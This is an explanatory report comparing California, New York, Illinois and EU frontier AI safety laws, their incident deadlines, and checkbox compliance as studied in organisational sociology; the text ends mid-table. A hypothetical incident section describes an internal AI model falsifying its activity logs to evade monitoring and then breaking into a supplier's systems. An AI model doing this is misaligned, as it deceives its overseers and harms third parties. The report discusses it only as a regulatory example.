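# Regulatory fragmentation and checkbox compliance in AI safety

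## What the new AI safety laws require

AI safety laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to plan for severe accidents and misuse, publish those plans, and report serious incidents to a public authority. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a law since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes similar duties on many of the same companies. Several authorities therefore regulate the same activity under rules that overlap but do not fully match, which is called regulatory fragmentation. The laws also rely largely on documents, so a company can meet a rule's formal demands without changing its conduct or the risk the rule is meant to address, a practice known as checkbox compliance.

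A developer can publish its safety plan, file its reports on time and satisfy every authority. Whether this makes its model safer depends first on what the laws require and how much they leave the developer to decide.

### Who and what the laws cover

New York and Illinois took most of their definitions from California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

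Computing power is a rough measure of danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, pointed out that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the computing threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or trick out of their safeguards than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models. Partly for this reason, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to change the definitions.

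The laws address catastrophic risk, which the three states define in nearly identical words. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, as well as losses from a fall in share prices. The laws do not cover biased hiring tools or defamatory chatbots.

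A large frontier developer's main duty is to write a safety framework describing how it identifies, tests for and limits such risks. SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must address, including the capability levels at which the developer would consider a model dangerous, the protections it adds when a model reaches them, and the review it carries out before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the security of the model's weights, the numerical parameters someone would have to copy to steal the model. For example, a developer might write that it will test each new model on questions about making pathogens, and that if the model scores above a certain level, it will add extra filters and tighten security before release.

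### Three ways to regulate

Governments have broadly three ways to make a company reduce a danger. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes them by the stage of the company's work at which the government intervenes. A technology-based rule prescribes the control itself, such as a filter that every factory must fit to its chimney. A performance-based rule prescribes the result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical, and lets each firm find the cheapest way to meet it. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to study its own hazards and write its own controls.

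Meat processing is one example. Regulations that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996 require meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at every step of production, find the points where they can stop contamination, set a limit for each point (such as a minimum cooking temperature), and record whether they stay within it. The department publishes guidance but does not choose the limits.

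Coglianese and Lazer saw the strongest case for this approach where regulators cannot easily measure the harm, which makes a performance standard impractical, and where firms also differ too much, or change their methods too fast, for one prescribed technology to suit them all. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. Catastrophes on the scale the laws address are too rare to be used to grade developers, and tests before release are a weak substitute because AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. A fixed technical rule is unsuitable mostly because the models change so fast. The companies are perhaps not so varied, since a handful of them train broadly similar models.

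Legislators also tried to prescribe specific controls or results. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely before they began training it. Critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer cannot easily switch off copies that other people have downloaded. New York's legislature came closer to prescribing a result. The bill it passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of any frontier model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a standard that requires developers to estimate the risk first. Neither provision appears in the enacted laws.

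Management-based regulation can fail because the firm knows more about its hazards than the regulator does and has little reason to spend money on those that fall mainly on other people. Coglianese and Lazer warned that firms will probably not act on the costly parts of their plans unless regulators can get them to build public goals into those plans and carry them out. A Massachusetts law, for example, requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to draw up a plan to use less and have a state-authorized planner certify it, but the firms need not follow the plan and the public cannot read it.

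The AI safety laws require a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and breaking it can bring a fine. But compliance can become paperwork, because a developer can write a weak framework. Singer and Phillips-Robins write that SB 53 does not specify what standards or methods a company has to adopt, only that the company must follow the ones it has set down. A developer that runs a pathogen test, for example, could set the danger level so high that no foreseeable model would reach it, run the test faithfully, publish the score and be in full compliance with its framework. In the meat industry, federal inspectors can take their own samples, and a plant that ships contaminated meat is in violation whatever its plan said. None of the three state laws provides for an official to check the model itself.

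### From voluntary promises to law

The laws grew out of promises the industry had already made. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in connection with a government summit in Seoul. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, counts 20 signatories and finds the same four elements in the commitments as in the later laws: a safety framework, risk assessment, risk reduction, and publication. The commitments are voluntary, so no authority enforces them or penalizes companies for breaking them. By September 2025, the California Legislature had found that the major developers had made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Much of SB 53 made that practice a legal requirement.

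**European Union.** The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes the Act as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as credit scoring, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks. All providers of these models must supply documentation. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties, and its safety and security chapter calls for a framework much like the American ones. The Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the timetable in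 the Act's 2024 text, the duties applied from August 2, 2025 and the fines from August 2, 2026.

**California.** Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Besides the framework, a large developer must publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk. The developer may publish the report on the day of release and doesn't need any official to approve it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

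All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The category is narrow. For instance, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring qualifies without any injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only the state Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't face that fine.

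**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's rules on frameworks and release reports but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large developers must register with this office and share its costs. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature first passed.

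**Illinois.** Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirements for registration, release reports and 72-hour incident reports begin on January 1, 2027. The duty to publish a framework and the annual audit begin on January 1, 2028. Incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, not whether its models are safe.

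### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to advise on how the state should govern AI. This led to the California Report of June 2025, which endorses no particular bill. However, SB 53 cites the report and repeats several of its principles almost word for word.

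Bommasani and colleagues started from a shortage of evidence. The science of AI is immature, experts disagree about how likely the worst harms are, and the companies that know most about their models disclose little about how they build and test them. Bommasani and colleagues still opposed waiting for harms to occur before acting, because some could be irreversible and early choices in a technology are hard to undo. They proposed letting companies apply their own expertise while requiring them to publish what they do, an approach they summed up as "trust but verify". Whistleblowers, outside evaluators and a system for reporting harms after release would give others the means to check.

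Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting such laws into practice, restate the problem as a dilemma. If legislators act early they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait they leave the public exposed. A law that generates evidence is meant to ease the choice, since later rules can build on what it brings to light. (The guide's lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, so this is a sympathetic account.)

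This reasoning complicates the complaint that the laws merely produce documents. Coglianese and Lazer had already noted that compulsory disclosure can be meant to change how a firm behaves or to inform the public as a goal in itself. SB 53 has both purposes. If a company published a candid framework but changed nothing internally, legislators could still learn from it, and the law would have partly worked. An evasive framework would serve neither purpose. The California Legislature conceded in its findings that transparency would not be enough, and that safety would depend partly on developers taking "due care".

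Whether the documents are candid depends on how they are verified, and SB 53 adopts only some of the verification measures in the California Report. It requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. An earlier version would also have required independent audits from 2030, but an analysis for a California State Assembly committee lists their removal among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. A large developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it does not have to involve any. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue a developer that makes a false statement or violates its own framework. SB 53 itself gives neither office the power to test a model or inspect the records behind a published summary. If a developer quietly departs from its framework, the state will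 probably find out only if an employee reports it.

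## How fragmented AI safety law is

A company that sells a frontier model across the United States and the European Union must answer to authorities in California, New York, Illinois and Brussels. Critics call this fragmented, a word that covers four situations with quite different effects on a company.

Overlap occurs when several authorities require the same thing, for example when three states each require a copy of one safety report. Divergence occurs when their requirements differ but a company can still meet them all. For example, a developer that must report an accident to one state within 72 hours and to another within 15 days can meet both deadlines. In a conflict, obeying one rule means breaking another, as would happen if one state ordered a developer to publish a test result and another ordered it to keep the result secret. Instability occurs when rules change before or soon after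 they take effect, so companies may prepare for duties that never apply. Only conflict makes full compliance impossible, while the other three make it more expensive or harder to plan.

### What the counts of AI laws include

People who describe American AI law as a patchwork usually cite the large number of state bills. In his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer warned of "costly parochial AI policies" and cited more than 1,000 pending state bills. By March 2026 the number had reached 1,561 across 45 states, according to the article *US States Pass AI Laws Despite Federal Pushback* (2026).

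Most bills fail, so counts of enacted laws are much smaller. Built In's *State AI Regulations*, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reports that 38 states adopted more than 100 AI laws in the first half of 2025. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* counts 276 enacted bills, including bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery and state budgets that pay for AI research. In the trade association CCIA's *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, Jones (2026) warned of "increasingly fragmented requirements" based on a similarly broad survey, which covers AI safety along with chatbots, children's online safety, watermarks and digital replicas of real people.

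Only three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws that deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models. Even if the Institute for Family Studies counted all three laws, they would make up about 1% of its total. Frontier developers also sell chatbots, so they have to obey the chatbot laws, but those laws have little to do with whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

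The fragmentation is more obvious in rules on automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compared the California and Colorado rules that take effect on January 1, 2027. California's apply only when software substantially replaces a human decision-maker. Colorado's also apply when software guides or assists a person, if its output materially influences the decision. An employer that uses software to score applicants, and whose recruiters properly review every score, could therefore be exempt in California and covered in Colorado.

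### Three states with one template

The three frontier laws overlap heavily. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as using "the same core regulatory template". GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* treats them as an apparently coordinated set that creates "a coherent compliance regime". A developer should therefore be able to post one safety framework on its website and use it in all three states with few changes.

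A developer with customers nationwide cannot choose which state's law to follow. The Illinois law applies even if only part of a model's development, deployment or operation takes place there, as Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* points out. The work that developers must repeat for each state is mostly filing. A large developer must send summaries of the risks from its internal use of models to California's Office of Emergency Services, to the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and to Illinois's emergency management agency.

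Narayan (2026) proposed in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help the states at least as much as the companies, because sending much the same summary to three offices is a small expense for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue.

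### Where the rules differ

The fullest comparison comes from CSIS, which examined nine frameworks: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal by Anthropic. CSIS found that the frameworks govern models in similar ways. All nine contain the four elements of the Seoul commitments, such as safety frameworks and risk assessments. But they differ in scope, with different rules on which companies have duties, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks matter, and how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

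| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing threshold** | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California | 10²⁵ operations for the heaviest duties; the AI Office can also designate smaller models |
| **Revenue threshold** | More than $500 million for the heaviest duties | Same as California | Same as California | None |
| **Risks covered** | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; loss of control | Same as California | Same as California | Similar risks, plus large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights |
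| **Definition of catastrophe** | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as California | Same as California | No such minimum; a "serious incident" can be serious harm to one person |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
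| **Outside audits** | Optional; developers disclose any use of outside evaluators | Optional, as in California | Required every year from 2028 | The voluntary Code calls for outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes, for some employees | None in the final law | Yes, with added duties on internal reporting | Yes, under a separate EU directive |

Some of these entries need qualification. CSIS gives 15 days as the usual deadline in Illinois, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* and Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) both give 72 hours. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of employees who qualify for California's whistleblower protection.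 In Europe, a company that has signed the Code can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The largest gap is between the EU and the three states. Using May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the EU's threshold covers about six times as many models. That ratio is uncertain because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use and outsiders have to estimate it. The laws also differ widely in the harms they cover. A model that caused one person's death could trigger a report in Europe even if nothing close to a catastrophe, as the state laws define it, had been possible.

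CSIS attributes the similarities to the people involved. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and, shortly after Newsom vetoed it, began chairing the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani was vice chair of the Code's transparency group and a lead writer of the California Report. State legislators coordinated their bills, and many of the same advocacy groups worked in both the United States and Europe. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their views almost everywhere. CSIS therefore doubts that the EU simply exported its rules. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example, comes from a 2023 executive order by President Joe Biden.

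This account is plausible, though it shows who took part and not who persuaded whom. It also suggests that the rules may match closely because none of them requires very much. CSIS describes the shared measures as the "minimum common denominator" that everyone involved could accept, and notes that bills tended to lose their most controversial provisions as they advanced. New York's and California's bills both lost mandatory outside audits, for example. CSIS suspects that SB 53 then had a "lock-in effect", with later bills adopting its weaker requirements.

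*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute think tank, takes a more favorable view of that outcome. It compares the same three state laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

### One incident and its deadlines

A hypothetical case illustrates these differences. A large frontier developer has signed the EU's Code and sells a model in all four jurisdictions. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers find that a copy of the model running inside the company has been falsifying its activity logs to avoid monitoring. This happened during ordinary work, not a test, and nobody has been hurt. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the safety team concludes that the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. At 9 a.m. on Friday, investigators discover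 that the model used the unmonitored hours to break into a supplier's computers and copy its files.

The state laws all treat this kind of deception as a critical safety incident. New York's definition, set out in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, matches California's on this point. But the deadlines run from different moments. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's starts from "a determination" that one has occurred, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Crowell & Moring explain that in Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A cautious lawyer would start the California and Illinois periods on Monday.

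| Jurisdiction | Who must be told | What starts the period | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Monday's evidence | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. |
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Wednesday's conclusion | Saturday, March 6, 9 a.m. |
| European Union | AI Office | Friday's discovery of the break-in | Wednesday, March 10 |
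| California | Office of Emergency Services | Monday's discovery | Tuesday, March 16 |

Before Friday, the developer probably owes the EU no report, because false logs alone have not injured anyone, damaged property or breached another company's security. After the break-in, the Code gives the developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Even then the legal duty is uncertain, since the Code is voluntary and the Act's own definition is open to dispute. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may partly explain why.

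If the break-in had put lives in imminent danger, the deadline would have dropped to 24 hours in all three states. In California and New York, the developer would have had to alert the police or another suitable agency.

If a customer directs the break-in instead, and the model hides nothing from its developer, the Code's five-day deadline could still apply, but no state requires a report unless the incident involves a catastrophe, or a death or injury from a loss of control or stolen weights. The EU and American rules therefore differ in more than strictness, so a developer can't assume that following the toughest regime satisfies the rest. It has to check every incident against two definitions, which is inconvenient but feasible.

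### No true conflict so far

No one appears to have found a true conflict between frontier safety rules. CSIS's comparison found differences in scope and timing but no incompatible duties. CCIA's announcement criticizes varying definitions, obligations and enforcement standards, which are differences rather than conflicts. *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, says companies must satisfy "conflicting regulations simultaneously" in the EU, the United States and China. However, its examples concern personal data transfers, labels on AI-generated content and export controls, and it does not identify two frontier safety duties that conflict.

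The laws are new, and New York's and Illinois's have not yet taken effect, so a conflict could still emerge. National security rules are perhaps the most likely source. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive in June 2026 that blocked people without US citizenship from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. A developer that received such a demand while under a similar directive might be unable to obey both.

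### Rules that change before they apply

Instability is easier to find. New York's March 2026 amendment repealed the original RAISE Act and replaced it with a new text, as the New York State Senate's copy shows. No developer had been required to comply with the original yet. The new text brought New York's law closer to California's, so in this case instability reduced divergence.

California has not rewritten SB 53, but it may soon add to it. In an executive order of September 18, 2026, Newsom told state agencies to draw up recommendations by November 16 on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, shutdown mechanisms and broader incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In Europe, legislators agreed in May 2026 to delay parts of the AI Act.

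The most extreme example is Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination rather than frontier safety. It covered AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, healthcare and similar matters. Developers of these systems and the businesses using them would have had to assess the systems' effects, adopt risk management policies and make disclosures to the state's Attorney General. According to LexBlog, Governor Jared Polis publicly invited legislators to revise the act when he signed it in 2024. They could not agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

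McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports that the AI company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to overturn the act on constitutional grounds. The US Department of Justice joined the case on April 24, arguing that the act compelled speech and forced companies to take race and sex into account. Three days later, a federal magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's Attorney General. xAI agreed not to seek a preliminary injunction until Colorado had finished writing rules for the act or any law that replaced it. In return, the Attorney General agreed not to enforce the act or investigate violations until 14 days after the court ruled on that request.

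Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the retreat to growing concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws. The new law drops the impact assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system is involved in an important decision about them, explain an unfavorable result within 30 days, and let them correct wrong data and get a human review. For the first three years, the Attorney General must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

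The dispute continued after the rewrite. The privacy group EPIC suggested in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the rewrite could make some or all of xAI's claims moot, while McDermott expected both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law as well. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a July Trump administration proposal aimed at state AI laws still singled out the Colorado act that legislators had already repealed.

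Colorado's Department of Law issued interim draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would appear only shortly before companies had to follow them, and asked the department to give companies at least twelve months after publication. The department had offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw noted that this statement would not bind the department later.

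Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the lawsuit was continuing in October and enforcement remained suspended. Zweifel-Keegan reported that, as of November 20, the replacement law was still due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The original act never took effect, so companies that prepared impact assessments in time for February 2026 bore an expense that those that waited avoided.

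## What counts as checkbox compliance

The impact assessments that companies prepared for Colorado's original act may still have been useful. If an employer preparing one had discovered that its screening software turned away qualified older applicants, and had replaced the software, applicants would have benefited. Another employer might have completed every section of the same form, and so also had an assessment to show the state, but kept its software without anyone considering what result would make them stop using it.

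Sociologists have studied the second kind of behavior since the 1970s, mostly in schools and personnel departments, under the names decoupling and symbolic compliance. Much of their work suggests that an organization can come to behave this way without anyone intending to deceive.

### Ceremony, law and audit

John Meyer and Brian Rowan started this line of research with *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organizations adopt many of their departments, job titles and procedures because outsiders expect to see them. Earlier theorists had mostly explained these as tools for coordinating work. A school with certified teachers, a set curriculum and standard grades looks like a proper school to parents and officials, who send it pupils and money. Learning is harder to observe, and close inspection might embarrass everyone, so administrators rarely inspect the teaching and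 instead trust that it is going well. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of formal structure from daily work decoupling, and they thought it often helped an organization survive.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman asked what happens when the outside pressure comes from a law. Her 1992 article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* used a survey of 346 American organizations to study how they responded to civil rights law. In *Working Law* (2016) she set out the whole process in six steps:

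1. Legislators pass an ambiguous law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination in employment, but it does not define discrimination or list what an employer must do to avoid it.
2. Personnel managers and lawyers tell employers what the law demands. They tend to play up the risk of lawsuits and to recommend solutions that they themselves would run.
3. Employers create equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures. These spread until an employer without them looks suspect.
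4. Managers inside the company recast legal problems as management problems. A complaint of racial bias becomes a personality clash, for example.
5. The new structures affect who sues. Some employees complain internally instead of going to court, and others assume that a company with a policy must be treating people fairly.
6. Judges, who now see the same offices and policies everywhere, accept them as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they work.

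By the end, companies have supplied much of the law's meaning. Two 1998 Supreme Court decisions illustrate the last step. They gave employers a defense for cases where a supervisor harasses an employee but does not fire or demote them. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. The usual evidence of reasonable care is a written policy with a complaint procedure.

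Edelman did not claim that all these offices were shams. Some changed how companies hired and promoted people, and her complaint was that courts had stopped checking which ones did. Her evidence is also stronger on how the offices spread and how judges treated them than on how much discrimination a clearer law would have prevented. (The legal scholar Ari Waldman later applied her account to privacy law.)

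Frontier AI law fits the early steps quite well. The states let developers choose their own danger levels, and a profession is forming around the work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work in companies, covering fairness and privacy as well as safety. It found that the work had become more professional and that companies increasingly used toolkits and guidelines, but that practitioners often lacked training and support from their employers. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review is better evidence of what companies have adopted than of what those practices achieved.

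In Edelman's account, courts took decades to reach the last step, accepting employers' own procedures as a measure of compliance. SB 53 partly starts at that step, because it holds developers to standards they write themselves.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting professor Michael Power described how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors cannot watch every operation or lecture, so they usually examine the organization's own controls, such as whether a procedure exists and whether someone signed the record. Power saw two ways this could go wrong. The organization may set up a small office that satisfies the auditors and keeps them away from everyone else, or the audit may distort the work itself, as when academics choose research that will score well in the next assessment. He called audits "rituals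 of verification" because they can reassure people even when they reveal very little.

### Two gaps with different remedies

Bromley and Powell gave the two failures their current names in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). A company has a policy-practice gap when it does not do what its documents say. It has a means-ends gap when it follows them but this does little to achieve their goal. For example, a developer's framework might require a pathogen test before every release. If staff skip the test, the developer has a policy-practice gap. If they run it faithfully, but its textbook questions reveal nothing about whether the model could help in a laboratory, the developer has a means-ends gap.

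Bromley and Powell argued that the means-ends gap had become more common and more consequential than the policy-practice gap, and that researchers had overlooked it. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) describes how organizations move from the policy-practice gap to the means-ends gap. As outsiders monitor them more closely, they put real effort into policies they first adopted for show, but may still miss the goal. British police forces, for example, introduced part-time working, but the number of part-time posts rose only marginally.

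Neither gap requires bad faith. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) used 359 interviews to study 17 multinational corporations. They found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When a company left the response to local units without coordinating them, the gap could be deliberate or unintended.

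Inspections, whistleblowers and fines can close a policy-practice gap, because someone can compare the document with what the staff did. They do much less to close a means-ends gap, because an auditor who confirms that a developer ran its useless pathogen test on every model will find nothing wrong. Closing that gap requires research into whether the test predicts real danger, and the developer must be free to replace the test if it doesn't. The Illinois audits check only legal compliance, so they mainly address the policy-practice gap.

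The remedies can also work against each other. Frank Wijen argued this about sustainability standards in a 2014 paper, and Haack and Schoeneborn replied in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (2014). Strict, uniform rules make it easier to see who complies, but where nobody knows exactly what works, they also stop people from adapting their methods to the problem.

Anthropic has reported a small example from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety framework it first published in 2023. The policy originally required a full round of model tests every three months. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late, but said the delay had given its teams time to improve the tests. It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than well. On this account, a minor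 policy-practice gap had narrowed a means-ends gap. Anthropic was judging itself, however, and the explanation is favorable to it. The same review also disclosed a more worrying lapse. Some tests had omitted basic prompting techniques that bring out a model's full ability, so they could have made a model look safer than it was.

### What checkbox compliance is not

A developer that discovers a reportable incident and tells nobody is breaking the law. The authorities have to detect and penalize the violation, but they do not need a theory of symbolic compliance to explain it.

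A gap between policy and practice is illegal under some laws but not others. Massachusetts firms can lawfully choose not to carry out their toxic-chemical plans, but a large developer in California has to follow its framework. This leaves the developer fewer lawful options for empty compliance. It can still write commitments too vague to break, or precise ones that do little for safety.

Exploiting a rule's wording is also different from checkbox compliance. A company that stops training a model just short of 10²⁶ operations to avoid being covered by SB 53 has changed its conduct in response to the law, though not in the way legislators wanted. Legislators can respond by redrafting the threshold, but that would not stop a company from accepting that the law covers it and filing an empty framework.

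Paperwork can be useful even when it is routine. On almost every flight, nobody looks at the flight recorder's data, but investigators may depend on it after a crash. A dated record of who approved a model's release, and what they knew at the time, could be just as useful after an AI accident.

### A test for documents

A practical way to identify checkbox compliance is to ask which finding in a document would have changed which decision. A good answer includes the result, the decision and the person responsible. For example, a developer might say that if a model had scored above a set level on its pathogen test, the head of safety would have held the release until new filters were ready. "We take all results into account" is too vague. The answer is more believable if the developer can show that it has held a release before, or at least that the head of safety had the results in time to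 act on them.

The standard is whether a different test result could have changed a decision, so a reassuring result can meet it even though it changed nothing. But a badly designed pathogen test could also meet it by delaying one release and allowing another, without reducing the risk. Someone still has to check whether the test's findings track the danger.

Three cases are harder.

A developer may already have had a good framework when SB 53 took effect and simply republished it. If its test results can stop a release, the framework is substantive, even though the law did not cause the developer to write it. The law might still matter later by making the framework harder to drop. Anthropic argued in December 2025 that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly". A developer can still weaken its framework under SB 53, but it must publish the new version and a justification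 within 30 days.

Even a thorough safety evaluation is not a check on a launch if executives will not move the launch date. It may still affect other decisions, such as which users get access, what filters the company adds, or how it trains the next model. If nobody would have made any of these decisions differently because of the results, the evaluation was a checkbox exercise, however good the science. It could still be worth publishing for outside researchers or legislators, whose decisions also matter.

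**An accurate filing that nobody reads.** Suppose a developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a candid, confidential summary of the risks from its internal models, but the office never reads it. If the assessment behind the summary guided the developer's staff, the developer has complied substantively. The filing has achieved little so far, which is the state's fault. It may still be useful, because an executive who must sign an accurate summary may look harder at the risks, and investigators could use it later.

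### Anthropic's two documents

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said this would be its compliance document "for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company believed best practice should be.

Anthropic has since revised the voluntary policy several times but kept the separation. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, puts legal requirements that exceed or differ from the policy in separate documents. It also uses its own meaning of catastrophic risk, with existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would meet SB 53's definition but might fall well short of the policy's meaning.

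OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

| Document | Status | Main risks covered |
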